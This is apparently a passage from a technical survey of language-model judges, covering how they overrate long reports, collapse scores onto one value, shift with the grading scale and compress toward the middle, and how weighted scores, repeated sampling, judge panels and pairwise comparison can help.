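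Two of the worst errors show how a judge can overrate a long report. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The 12,000-token report covered the software at length but spent only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. Another user asked about Streamable HTTP, a technology from Anthropic, and the report described a different streaming feature. Qwen3-Max treated the two as the same and scored the report 8.85, while the human score was 5.37. It might have overrated a shorter report with the same mistake just as much.

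### Pairs judged against a document

The answers in ContextualJudgeBench are short, but the judge also gets a document that they must be faithful to. In *Does Context Matter?* (2025), Xu, Bansal and colleagues describe its 2,000 pairs of responses, which answer questions about a document or summarise one. The documents average 1,048 tokens, and even the longest, at about 11,000, easily fits in the 128K context windows of most of the judges.

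The judge has to apply four criteria in order:

1. If the document doesn't contain the answer, the response that declines to answer wins. If it does, the response that answers wins.
2. If both responses answer, the more faithful one wins.
3. If they are equally faithful, the more complete one wins.
4. If they are equally complete, the more concise one wins.

Xu and colleagues checked this order against 411 pairs of summaries that people had already compared. The preferred summary was at least as factual in 94% of pairs, more complete in 89% and more concise in 74%.

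A judge gets credit for a pair only if it picks the right response in both orders, so guessing gives 25%. OpenAI's o1 did best with 55.3%, followed by o3-mini with 52.6% and DeepSeek-R1 with 51.9%. Among the trained judges, SFRJudge-70B scored highest, with 51.4%.

The researchers then repeated the test with prompts that named only the criterion that decided each pair. The table gives o1's scores:

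| Deciding criterion | Average document (tokens) | All criteria in order (%) | One criterion named (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, question has an answer | 1,444 | 96.0 | 94.8 |
| Refusal, question has no answer | 418 | 48.4 | 47.2 |
| Faithfulness, questions | 414 | 84.4 | 85.2 |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 1,754 | 59.2 | 61.2 |
| Completeness, questions | 658 | 48.4 | 50.0 |
| Completeness, summaries | 1,066 | 63.7 | 64.5 |
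| Conciseness, questions | 1,086 | 15.3 | 64.3 |
| Conciseness, summaries | 1,557 | 27.0 | 37.3 |

Naming the criterion raised o1's average to 63.1%, but almost all of the gain was in conciseness. With the full list, o1 did worse than guessing on concise answers to questions, probably because it favoured the longer response, which averaged 281 tokens, compared with 116 for the shorter one. The shorter prompt also told the judge that responses should not contain more than the instruction asked for, which may explain some of the improvement.

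Judges also sometimes reached the correct verdict without using the right criterion. For six judges that write explanations, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether each explanation relied on the criterion meant to decide the pair. Average accuracy was about 20 points lower when a correct verdict counted only if its explanation relied on that criterion.

Accuracy generally fell as documents and responses got longer. For six strong judges with documents of more than about 1,000 tokens, it was 64% on the shortest responses and 21% on the longest. With the shortest documents, it was 57% and 58%. However, these figures combine all the criteria, and long responses are most common among the conciseness questions, which judges get wrong for a different reason. The 21% may therefore be weak evidence that length lowers accuracy. In the table, o1 also went against the trend, doing far better on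 answerable questions with 1,444-token documents than on unanswerable ones with 418-token documents.

### Missed evidence, extra criteria and noisy labels

A judge may do badly on long material because it misses evidence, because it has more criteria to weigh, or because the human labels are less reliable. JudgeLM's paragraph test is the clearest evidence for the first cause. It changed only the text around the reference, so neither the criteria nor the labels can explain the drop in performance. However, the drop was small and the candidate answers were short.

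The location of the evidence also affects how easily a model finds it. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), models checking financial documents found errors near the end most easily and errors in the middle least easily. Missing information is even harder to notice, because the judge has to check whether each important fact in the source appears in the answer. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, the best setups found only 24.6% to 36.9% of the omissions that the researchers had planted. In an earlier study, physicians who reviewed notes without the source document caught about the same share.

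Length seems to matter much less when the judge checks one narrow fact. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports a small check on 500 facts, in which the judge was 92% accurate on short answers and 94% on long ones. Splitting a long answer into separate factual questions may therefore help, but it won't show whether the whole answer is well organised.

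ContextualJudgeBench gives the best evidence on how the number of criteria affects judging, because it changes the prompt while keeping the same pairs. When o1 had to apply the full list of criteria, its score fell sharply on conciseness and by at most 2 points on any other criterion. The rubric results on DeepResearch Bench suggest a related problem, that a judge without a rubric may weigh different qualities than the human graders do.

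The effect of noisy labels is harder to measure. On DeepResearch Bench, the experts' agreement with one another was 68.44%, and the judges with a rubric averaged 70.8%. The two figures may have been calculated differently, but they suggest the judges had little room to improve against these labels. Label noise is a less likely explanation for o1's 48.4% on unanswerable questions, because the researchers built each pair from a refusal and an invented answer.

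Several factors may explain why the judges' accuracy falls with length in LongJudgeBench. Longer worked answers may belong to harder problems, and people may also agree less about longer reports. Chen and colleagues give human agreement only for whole datasets, so their results cannot show whether agreement also falls with length.

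## Scores that pile up on one value

Score concentration is a pattern in which a judge gives most answers the same score. It produces many ties, and judges lose credit for ties on LongJudgeBench. Sometimes the answers are equally good. If they differ in quality, the concentration is a fault called score collapse, because the scores no longer show which answers are better.

### Measuring concentration

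The simplest measure of bunching is the share of answers that get the most common score. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 2,284 answers from 0 to 5 and gave 78.9% of them a 5.

The tie rate is the share of pairs in which both answers get the same score. If a share p of the answers gets a 5, two randomly chosen answers both get a 5 with probability p². Here p is 0.789, so about 62% of pairs tie at 5. Ties at lower scores can add at most 4.5 percentage points, which would happen if all the remaining answers got the same score.

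A user who wants to choose the best of several answers to one question needs to know how often those answers tie. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 use a 0–100 scale to score four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena questions. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and 66.5% of the pairs of answers to the same question tied, compared with 16.1% under the quality labels supplied with the data. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest, breaking ties at random, gave only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have given.

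The usual check, which correlates scores with labels over all answers, would have missed this problem. For GPT-5 that correlation was 0.47, but much of it came from some questions having better answers overall than others. Among answers to the same question, the correlation was 0.27.

Neither the most frequent score nor the tie rate shows whether a judge can separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half:

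AUROC = P(correct answer scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

An AUROC of 1 means that every correct answer scores above every wrong one, and guessing gives 0.5. Ties lower AUROC only when they are between a correct answer and a wrong one.

Giving ties half credit also helps to interpret results on pairs. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges scored single responses from 1 to 5 without a reference. Llama 70B gave the better response in a pair a higher score 50.1% of the time and a higher or equal score 92.6% of the time, so it tied on 42.5% of pairs. With half credit for ties, its accuracy is 71%. InternLM2.5 20B tied on 69% of pairs, and its accuracy by the same calculation is 51%, barely better than guessing.

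### When the top scores are deserved

Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are correct. Two judges each give 79 answers a 5 and the other 21 a 2:

| | Correct answers given 5 | Wrong answers given 5 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 78 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 0.96 |
| Judge B | 63 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 0.49 |

The judges have the same share of top scores and the same tie rate, but Judge A is nearly always right and Judge B is no better than guessing. Even Judge B gave most of its 5s to correct answers (63 of 79), because most answers were correct. A user therefore has to check the scores of the wrong answers to tell collapse from a correct result. As with kappa, this requires a test set with enough wrong answers.

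In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o scored answers from 0 to 5 on five qualities, with a reference answer in the prompt. All ten models averaged between 4.97 and 5.00 on freedom from demographic bias, including a very small model that averaged 1.83 for reasoning. These scores are probably deserved, because the questions were not designed to provoke biased answers, but they do not show whether GPT-4o would have noticed a biased answer. Some of the few low scores went to missing answers, and two went to medically sound answers that mentioned the patient's ethnicity.

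In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026), language models scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10 without a reference answer. Five of the nine solutions to each problem were wrong, yet the scores of two Qwen judges clustered near 10. These judges still separated right from wrong solutions almost as well as two GPT-OSS judges that spread their scores more (AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.69, against 0.69 and 0.71). Each judge scored every solution 64 times, so small differences in the average may still have put many solutions in the right order. Scoring each solution only once would have produced more ties.

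A user without correctness labels can check whether tied scores hide a difference by showing the judge both answers together. Landesberg had GPT-5 score the answers in 7,000 pairs separately and also compare them directly. The separate scores tied on 59.8% of pairs, and the direct comparisons tied on 3.9%. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied although the labels differed. GPT-5's direct comparisons were 78.5% accurate on these pairs, so many of the ties hid differences that it could detect.

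The evidence on GPT-5-mini's many 5s is mixed. Kim and colleagues calculated AUROC on two sets of questions with known answers, GPQA Main (graduate-level science) and AIME (competition mathematics). GPT-5-mini reached 0.913, so its scores there separated right answers from wrong ones well. They had no such check for open-ended requests. GPT-5-mini had also written all the answers it graded, which may have made it more likely to miss their mistakes.

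### One judge on thirteen scales

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues tested whether the choice of scale affects the scores. They kept the answers the same and changed only the lowest and highest possible scores in the prompt. They asked GPT-5-mini to consider correctness, completeness and quality and to return one number without an explanation. The prompt included a reference answer only when the question had one.

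To compare the scales, the researchers converted every score to a range from 0 to 100:

normalised score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The table gives average normalised scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests. The last column, calculated from the study's counts, shows how many answers across all six benchmarks in the main experiment moved by more than 10 points from their score on the 0–5 scale.

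| Scale | MATH-500 | Arena-Hard | Moved by more than 10 points (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 85.7 | 94.9 | 15.6 |
| 0 to 5 | 86.5 | 97.4 | – |
| 0 to 10 | 86.8 | 93.3 | 9.6 |
| 0 to 50 | 87.2 | 94.8 | 10.0 |
| 0 to 100 | 87.8 | 93.3 | 10.7 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 87.4 | 93.9 | 10.2 |
| 3 to 15 | 85.8 | 94.3 | 15.7 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 85.2 | 88.3 | 19.4 |
| −5 to 5 | 87.2 | 97.6 | 11.3 |
| −5 to 2 | 88.2 | 98.0 | 13.8 |
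| 0.74 to 1.48 | 85.4 | 89.9 | 24.0 |
| −3.7 to 8.9 | 89.1 | 94.9 | 14.6 |
| −2.35 to 7.85 | 88.3 | 94.5 | 16.1 |

Even changing the scale from 0–5 to 0–10 lowered the Arena-Hard average by 4.1 points. If two models were scored on different scales, a gap of that size may come from the scales rather than the models. Changes in individual scores can also cancel out in the average. On MATH-500, the averages for the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 scales differ by only 1.1 points, but the scores of 8.8% of the answers moved by more than 10 points.

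Rounding may explain some of the movement. If the judge uses whole numbers, neighbouring scores on the 0–5 scale are 20 points apart after conversion, and other scales have steps in different places. But across all twelve alternative scales, 5.7% of scores moved by more than 20 points, which is harder to explain by rounding.

The researchers added two more benchmarks, of user requests and writing tasks, to compare types of task. On average, 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points on tasks that require more judgement, compared with 11.8% on mathematics, science and programming. Arena-Hard was an exception among the judgement tasks, at 9.9%.

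A separate test used other ranges, including several with unusual end points. The last column of this table compares each range with the 0–100 scale:

| Range | Most frequent score | Share of answers (%) | Normalised | Moved by more than 10 points (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 2.0 | 82.1 | 100 | 14.2 |
| 3.0 to 4.0 | 4.0 | 77.0 | 100 | 15.9 |
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 7.0 | 77.9 | 100 | 16.0 |
| 1.3 to 2.04 | 2.04 | 53.1 | 100 | 12.1 |
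| 3.33 to 4.07 | 4.07 | 38.9 | 100 | 12.4 |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9 | 90 | 59.2 |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5 | 80 | 81.5 |

GPT-5-mini's most frequent score was 7.0 on both the 6.0–7.0 and the 6.2–7.2 scale. Rescaled to 0–100, a 7.0 becomes 100 on the first scale, where it is the maximum, and (7.0 − 6.2) / (7.2 − 6.2) × 100 = 80 on the second. With a pass mark of 90, it would pass on the first scale and fail on the second.

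Few people would choose a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, so the 81.5% figure is weak evidence about ordinary grading. The test is still useful because it separates the judge's bias toward certain numbers from its assessment of the answers, whereas on an ordinary scale a top score could come from either.

### Good order, wrong level

Kim and colleagues compared seventeen judges on two of the scales, 0–5 and 0.74–1.48. The answers again came from GPT-5-mini, and the questions from GPQA Main and AIME.

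| Judge | AUROC | Moved by more than 10 points (%) | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.934 | 12.7 | 3.7 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.931 | 17.5 | 7.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.930 | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.919 | 13.7 | 8.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.916 | 51.1 | 10.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.913 | 22.7 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.907 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.900 | 38.7 | 13.4 |
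| GPT-4o-mini | 0.898 | 25.0 | 7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.888 | 94.0 | 41.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.879 | 51.6 | 27.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.879 | 72.7 | 26.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.875 | 88.0 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.848 | 19.5 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.841 | 21.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.841 | 15.7 | 7.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.696 | 99.1 | 56.5 |

The best judges by AUROC also tended to have stable scores, but not always. Llama-3.1-70B separated correct from wrong answers fairly well, yet its scores changed by 41.3 points on average when the grading scale changed. Qwen3-8B separated them less well, but its scores changed by only 7.9 points. AUROC, like a rank correlation, depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot show whether they are too high or too low overall.

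Models can keep the same ranking even when their scores shift. When GPT-5-mini graded answers from eight models on six scales, the order of the models stayed the same on both MATH-500 and Arena-Hard. On Arena-Hard, the average score was 9.8 points lower on the 0.74–1.48 scale than on the 0–5 scale, with a drop of 7.2 points for the best model and 12.3 for the worst. Exact figures from the study's different experiments are hard to combine, since GPT-5-mini's own MATH-500 average on the 0–5 scale is 86.5 in one table and 97.8 in another.

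The HIV benchmark has a similar result with a reference answer and an ordinary scale. Four clinicians rated nine answers for potential harm. GPT-4o's safety scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 with theirs but averaged 1.22 points higher on a scale of 0 to 5. GPT-4o was therefore good at finding the more dangerous answers, but a fixed safety threshold based on the clinicians' scores would have passed too many of them.

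### Saying what earns the maximum

Kim and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. One listed every allowed score, such as 6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2. The other told the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct, perfect answer, the minimum to a completely incorrect one, and scores in between to partly correct ones. The table shows the share of answers on the 6.2–7.2 scale that differed by more than 10 points from their 0–5 score:

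| Benchmark | Original prompt (%) | Allowed scores listed (%) | Maximum explained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.8 | 25.4 | 3.2 |
| AIME | 63.3 | 25.8 | 14.2 |
| GPQA Main | 83.5 | 67.0 | 22.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 93.7 | 81.1 | 28.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 92.9 | 83.4 | 54.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 97.1 | 93.7 | 71.6 |

Explaining the maximum score worked better on every benchmark, especially those where an answer can be completely correct. On Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini still gave the maximum to only 24.2% of answers, perhaps because it rarely judges an open-ended answer to be perfect.

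This remedy corrects the level of the scores but does not spread them out. On MATH-500, 95.4% of answers got the maximum score when the prompt explained that score, compared with 72.4% when the prompt listed the allowed scores. These scores are right if nearly all the answers are correct, but they don't help a user choose among them. The researchers tested the instruction only on three unusual ranges, so its effect on a 0–5 or 0–10 scale is unknown. Choosing an ordinary scale avoids the worst errors in the first place.

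### Compression toward the middle

Scores can also pile up just inside the ends of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and other models on clock drawings, which clinicians use to screen for cognitive impairment. The models had a description of each score, from 0 for an unrecognisable clock to 5 for an accurate one, but no reference drawing. The test set had about 100 drawings at each human score, so an accurate judge would have used all six scores about equally often.

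GPT-5 was within one point of the human score on 92% of drawings. But it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that people had scored 5. The other models showed the same pattern, which also appeared in a set of drawings from Thailand.

Some compression is unavoidable, because any error on a drawing that belongs at either end of the scale moves its score toward the middle. An image model trained on the human scores erred toward the middle on 25.6% of drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5.

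Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 avoids extreme scores. This fits the low end, where 35% of the drawings that deserved a 0 got one, but only two of those that deserved a 1 did. GPT-5 could tell many of these drawings apart but was too reluctant to give a 0. At the high end, 22 drawings that deserved a 5 got one, but so did 26 that deserved a 4. Its 5s therefore did not separate the two groups, and adjusting the scores afterwards could not fix this.

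Adding 30 scored examples, five for each score, raised GPT-5's accuracy on drawings that deserved a 5 from 22% to 52%. For drawings that deserved a 0, accuracy rose only from 35% to 41%. To test whether caution about giving a diagnosis was affecting the scores, the researchers also removed the medical terms from the prompt. Accuracy on the best drawings fell to 5%, so this explanation is unlikely.

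When language models grade essays, their scores are bunched together and also differ from human scores in overall strictness. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 model judges graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges used the exam's grading criteria, and the study mentions no reference essays. Their correlations with the human scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.56, but their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it. Across all 12 judges, the average was about 88 points below.

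The judges' scores averaged 62 points above the human scores on the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below on the strongest fifth. Adding 88 points to every judge's score would remove the average difference but leave the scores about 150 points too high on the weakest essays and 128 too low on the strongest.

These figures probably exaggerate the compression. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by their human scores, which contain errors. The lowest fifth therefore includes essays that the human graders marked too harshly, and the highest fifth includes some that they marked too generously. Because of regression to the mean, even a judge with no compression would score the lowest fifth higher than the humans did and the highest fifth lower.

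To remove the shared error, Sunkavalli took four sets of English essays that two people had graded independently, sorted the essays by one person's scores and compared the judges with the other person. Compression remained in two sets, was absent in the third and reversed in the fourth. Compression is therefore real in some tasks, but 62 and 216 are best read as upper limits, and a correction that suits one set of essays may not suit another.

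Part of the error can be corrected using a sample of essays with human scores. With 100 such essays, subtracting each judge's average difference from the humans reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Adjusting the spread of the scores as well reduced it to 154. At a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before correction. With its average difference subtracted, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, which is still too many errors to let it decide alone who passes.

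Graders also have to repeat the correction when the judge changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same Portuguese essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5. If a school had switched versions without checking, its students' writing would have appeared to get worse.

### Possible causes

The scale experiments give direct evidence that judges are biased toward certain numbers. The clearest case is GPT-5-mini's use of 7.0 on both the 6.0–7.0 and the 6.2–7.2 scale. Roundness only partly explains this bias, because the same judge gave 4.6 more often than the maximum of 4.7, and 4.07 more often than the rounder 4.0. The language of the instructions also affects the scores. On the 0.74–1.48 scale, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum to 33.9% of English answers when the instructions were in English, 14.3% when they were in Chinese and 38.7% when they were in Japanese.

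Kim and colleagues measured these habits but say the mechanism is unclear. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes a related approach by Asato and colleagues, which estimates a model's preferred numbers by asking it for random ones. These estimates can help correct the probabilities that the model assigns to each score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared ways of reading a judge's preferences and found that using only the most likely score also adds to the ties.

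Vague criteria have been shown to cause wrong score levels, since explaining the maximum score changed the scores given to the same answers. But they don't fully explain why scores concentrate on one value. The clock-drawing prompt described every score and the results were still compressed, and a clearer prompt made GPT-5-mini's MATH-500 scores more concentrated.

Grading without a reference answer can also raise scores. When Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues removed the reference answer from GPT-4o's prompt, scores rose for every model, by an average of 0.73 points on the 0–5 scale. This can bunch scores near the top of the scale, although the average does not show how many answers received the same score.

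The influence of training scores is still conjecture. A judge trained mostly on examples with high scores might learn to give high scores by default. For general models, Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that training on human preferences passes on people's reluctance to use extreme ratings. They did not test this, and it would not explain why GPT-5-mini so often gives the maximum. Researchers could test the influence of training scores directly by training the same model on example sets with different score distributions and comparing the results.

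JudgeLM's single-answer mode gives the reference a fixed score of 10, which might also pull the graded answer's score toward 10 or make the judge less likely to give the top score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), a study of how earlier scores affect a judge, found downward shifts overall but almost no change for Llama-3.1-8B. A visible score can therefore affect some judges, but the study does not show how a fixed 10 affects JudgeLM.

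*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a closer test, in which the reference answer carries a score from 1 to 5. But the researchers wrote new reference answers for the scores from 1 to 4, so the text changes along with the score. Isolating the effect of the score would require keeping the reference text the same and changing only the score.

The scale, essay and clock-drawing studies did not test JudgeLM, so their results cannot be attributed to it. The ties that Zhu and colleagues reported do not show a pile-up, since a tie can occur at any score. In later tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, JudgeLM-7B evidently gave nearly all answers 5 points or fewer out of 10, so its scores did not pile up at the top. Anyone using JudgeLM can check for a pile-up by counting how often it gives each score to a set of answers that includes known mistakes.

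## Getting finer scores out of a judge

A judge that gives two answers the same score may still rate one slightly higher. Before a language model writes a score, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, including each allowed score. The printed score is usually just the most likely one. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, introduced a grading method that uses the other probabilities too. It multiplies each possible score s by its probability p(s) and adds up the results:

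score = Σ p(s) × s

Suppose a judge has these probabilities for two answers:

| | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Printed score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.30 |
| Answer B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 4 | 4.00 |

For answer A, the sum is 0.05 × 3 + 0.60 × 4 + 0.35 × 5 = 4.30. The printed scores tie, but the weighted scores put A ahead. Drawing one score at random for each answer would be a poor substitute, since A would score higher 40% of the time, B would score higher 16% of the time, and they would tie 44% of the time.

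Liu, Iter and colleagues noticed that on some tasks one digit usually dominates the scores, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. They also found that models usually give whole numbers even when told to use decimals. They tested weighted scores on news summaries that people had rated, without giving the models reference summaries. Weighting raised GPT-3.5's average rank correlation with the human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401, and GPT-4's from 0.502 to 0.514. GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so they had it score each summary 20 times and used the frequency of each score instead.

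On another measure of rank agreement, Kendall's τ, GPT-4 did worse with weighted scores (0.418) than without them (0.446). The researchers attribute this to how the measure treats ties. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three answers, a, b and c, ordered from best to worst. A judge that accepts a and b and rejects c gets about 0.82 on the common version of the measure, τ-b, although a user who wants the best answer would have to choose between a and b at random. The same judge gets 0.67 on another version, τ-a, which gives no credit for the tie. A lower τ-b therefore doesn't show that finer scores are worse.

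In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tested small judges on several datasets with five score ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100. Weighted scores beat the most likely score in most runs, but no range was always best.

### Twelve judges without references

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* examines both the weaknesses of printed scores and several alternatives. The researchers had 12 open models, three of them trained judges, rate responses to 5,000 prompts without reference answers. Each prompt had one preferred and one rejected response. Each model rated every response ten times on scales of 1–5 and 1–10, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.

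The ratings often changed from one run to the next. Even for the most stable judges, including Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, only 70% to 80% of ratings matched the judge's most frequent rating of the same response. For Llama 8B and Prometheus 2 7B, the figure was 40% to 50%. The ratings also bunched near the top of the scale. On the 1–10 scale, preferred responses often scored above 8, but Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B gave rejected responses an average of 7 to 8.

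The 1–10 scale produced fewer ties than the 1–5 scale but hardly any more information. Averaged over the 12 judges, the share of tied pairs fell from 53% to 36%, but with half credit for ties, agreement with GPT-4's preferences rose only from 60.4% to 61.0%. The judges ordered most of the formerly tied pairs little better than chance.

A 0–100 scale gives more distinct scores in practice than a 1–5 scale, but far fewer than 101. The three judges that Gondara and colleagues tested used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores, mostly multiples of five. They produced ties as often as a judge would if it used 7 to 10 scores equally often, compared with 3 to 4 scores on a 1–5 scale.

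The latent-information researchers then tried three scores taken from inside the judge. The first was the probability-weighted score, and the second was the probability that the judge would answer "yes" when asked whether the response was good. The third came from a probe, a small classifier they trained to read the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) at the point where it would write the rating.

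The table gives average accuracy on ten sets of answer pairs. The researchers broke ties between printed scores at random and trained probes for only three of these judges.

| Judge | Printed score, 1–10 (%) | Weighted score (%) | Probability of "yes" (%) | Probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene 70B | 78 | 82 | 74 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 | 80 | 75 | – |
| Phi-4 | 74 | 80 | 76 | 79 to 80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74 | 64 | 78 | 78 |
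| Prometheus 2 7B | 66 | 0 | 7 | 73 |

Weighting improved accuracy by 4 to 6 points for three judges but lowered it by 10 for Qwen3 14B, whose token probabilities predicted quality poorly. Prometheus, a trained judge, failed to follow the new prompts. The probes worked for both models, so the models' activations contained information about quality. But a probe needs training examples and access to the model's internals, which commercial services rarely give.

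The finer scores were better at ordering answers than at matching grades. On sets of single answers with labels from 1 to 5, weighted scores from Phi-4, Llama and Selene had average correlations of 0.59 to 0.64 with the labels, about the same as the models' printed scores. The "yes" probabilities did worse, at 0.52 to 0.53, because most of them were close to 0 or 1.

The improvement in ordering was larger when each prompt had 22 responses to rank. Weighting raised Llama's rank correlation with GPT-5-mini from 0.30 to 0.45 and Selene's from 0.40 to 0.48. But Qwen3 14B's fell from 0.40 to −0.15, so it tended to rank lower the responses that GPT-5-mini ranked higher. Users should therefore compare weighted and printed scores on a labelled sample before switching to weighted scores.

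### Written reasoning narrows the distribution

A judge that explains its verdict before scoring has less uncertainty for the weighted score to use. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* measured this by asking judges for scores on a 1–9 scale, with and without a brief explanation first. In the table, spread is the average standard deviation of the score probabilities, converted to points on that scale. Accuracy is for pairs from RewardBench, with each answer scored separately.

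| Judge | Explanation first | Spread (points) | Accuracy, most likely score (%) | Accuracy, weighted score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.31 | 85.1 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.82 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 0.48 | 69.6 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 0.81 | 72.2 | 79.3 |

The researchers attribute the narrow spread to the judge following a single line of reasoning before it gives a score. For example, once the judge has written that an answer omits an important date, a 4 may be almost certain, although a different explanation could have led to a 3 or a 5. The spread therefore reflects the judge's confidence in the score given that explanation, not its overall confidence about the answer.

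Leaving out the explanation can make a judge less accurate and less consistent. In the same study, Prometheus 2 7B chose the better of two answers in 75.4% of MT-Bench pairs when it wrote an explanation and 33.4% when it didn't. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing explanations generally made judges less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, weaker models often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest stayed about the same or improved.

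The narrowing result comes from 2024 models that wrote short explanations, so it is weak evidence about current models that reason at length. Gondara and colleagues switched reasoning off in their 2026 tests, so those tests don't cover this case either.

### Averaging repeated samples

If each explanation leads to its own score, a user can ask for several explanations and average the scores. This works even when the service doesn't reveal token probabilities. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested this averaging on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, each with one correct response and three worse ones. The judge wrote a short explanation and a score from 1 to 10 for each response. It had to score the correct response highest, and a tie counted as wrong.

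With one sample per response, GPT-5.4 was right on 71.7% of questions and tied on 20.4%. Averaging eight samples raised accuracy to 81.5% and reduced ties to 4.5%. Some of this gain comes from counting ties as wrong. Breaking the original ties at random could have made up to half of them correct, raising accuracy to as much as 81.9% without extra samples.

Eight samples cost only five times as much as one because the service charged for the prompt once. About 70% of the gain came with the first three samples, which would cost about 2.1 times as much as one at the same prices. A smaller model can be better value. Claude Haiku 4.5, with eight samples and one extra sentence of grading criteria, reached 85.8% at 1.3 times the cost of a single GPT-5.4 score.

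*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes calling the judge more often for answers whose scores vary most, since one call may be enough for an answer that always gets the same score.

### Why averaging leaves bias in place

A judge's score can be thought of as the score the answer deserves, plus a bias b that is the same every time, plus random noise. The average of k samples contains the whole bias but less of the noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the typical (root-mean-square) error is

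√(b² + σ²/k)

Suppose a judge is 0.8 points too generous and its noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. Averaging eight samples reduces the typical error from 1.28 points to 0.87, but more samples can never bring it below 0.8. A weighted score has the same limit, because it is the average that unlimited samples would approach.

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much judges' average scores differ. Five models answered the 80 MT-Bench questions and graded all the answers. Qwen 2.5 7B's answers averaged 5.99 out of 10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and 8.39 with Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen gave its own answers an average of 8.02, which tied it for first place, but the five judges together ranked it last.

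Using several judges cancels the differences between them. Rotating the judges, so that each grades an equal share of the answers, keeps the cost down. With five calls per question, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of trials with a single judge and 20% with rotating judges.

Averaging the panel's scores does not remove a bias that all the judges share. The 12 judges of Portuguese essays, for instance, were stricter than the human graders on average, so combining them would still give scores that are too low. Users need human labels on a sample of the answers to correct such a bias, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) concludes.

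### Pairwise grading gives an order

In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 tied far less often and chose better when it saw both answers at once. Direct comparison gave 61.2% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have given, while separate scores gave 21.1%. Both figures are somewhat high because they include 500 easy pairs in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful. In stricter tests with four answers and a limited number of calls, direct comparison didn't always help.

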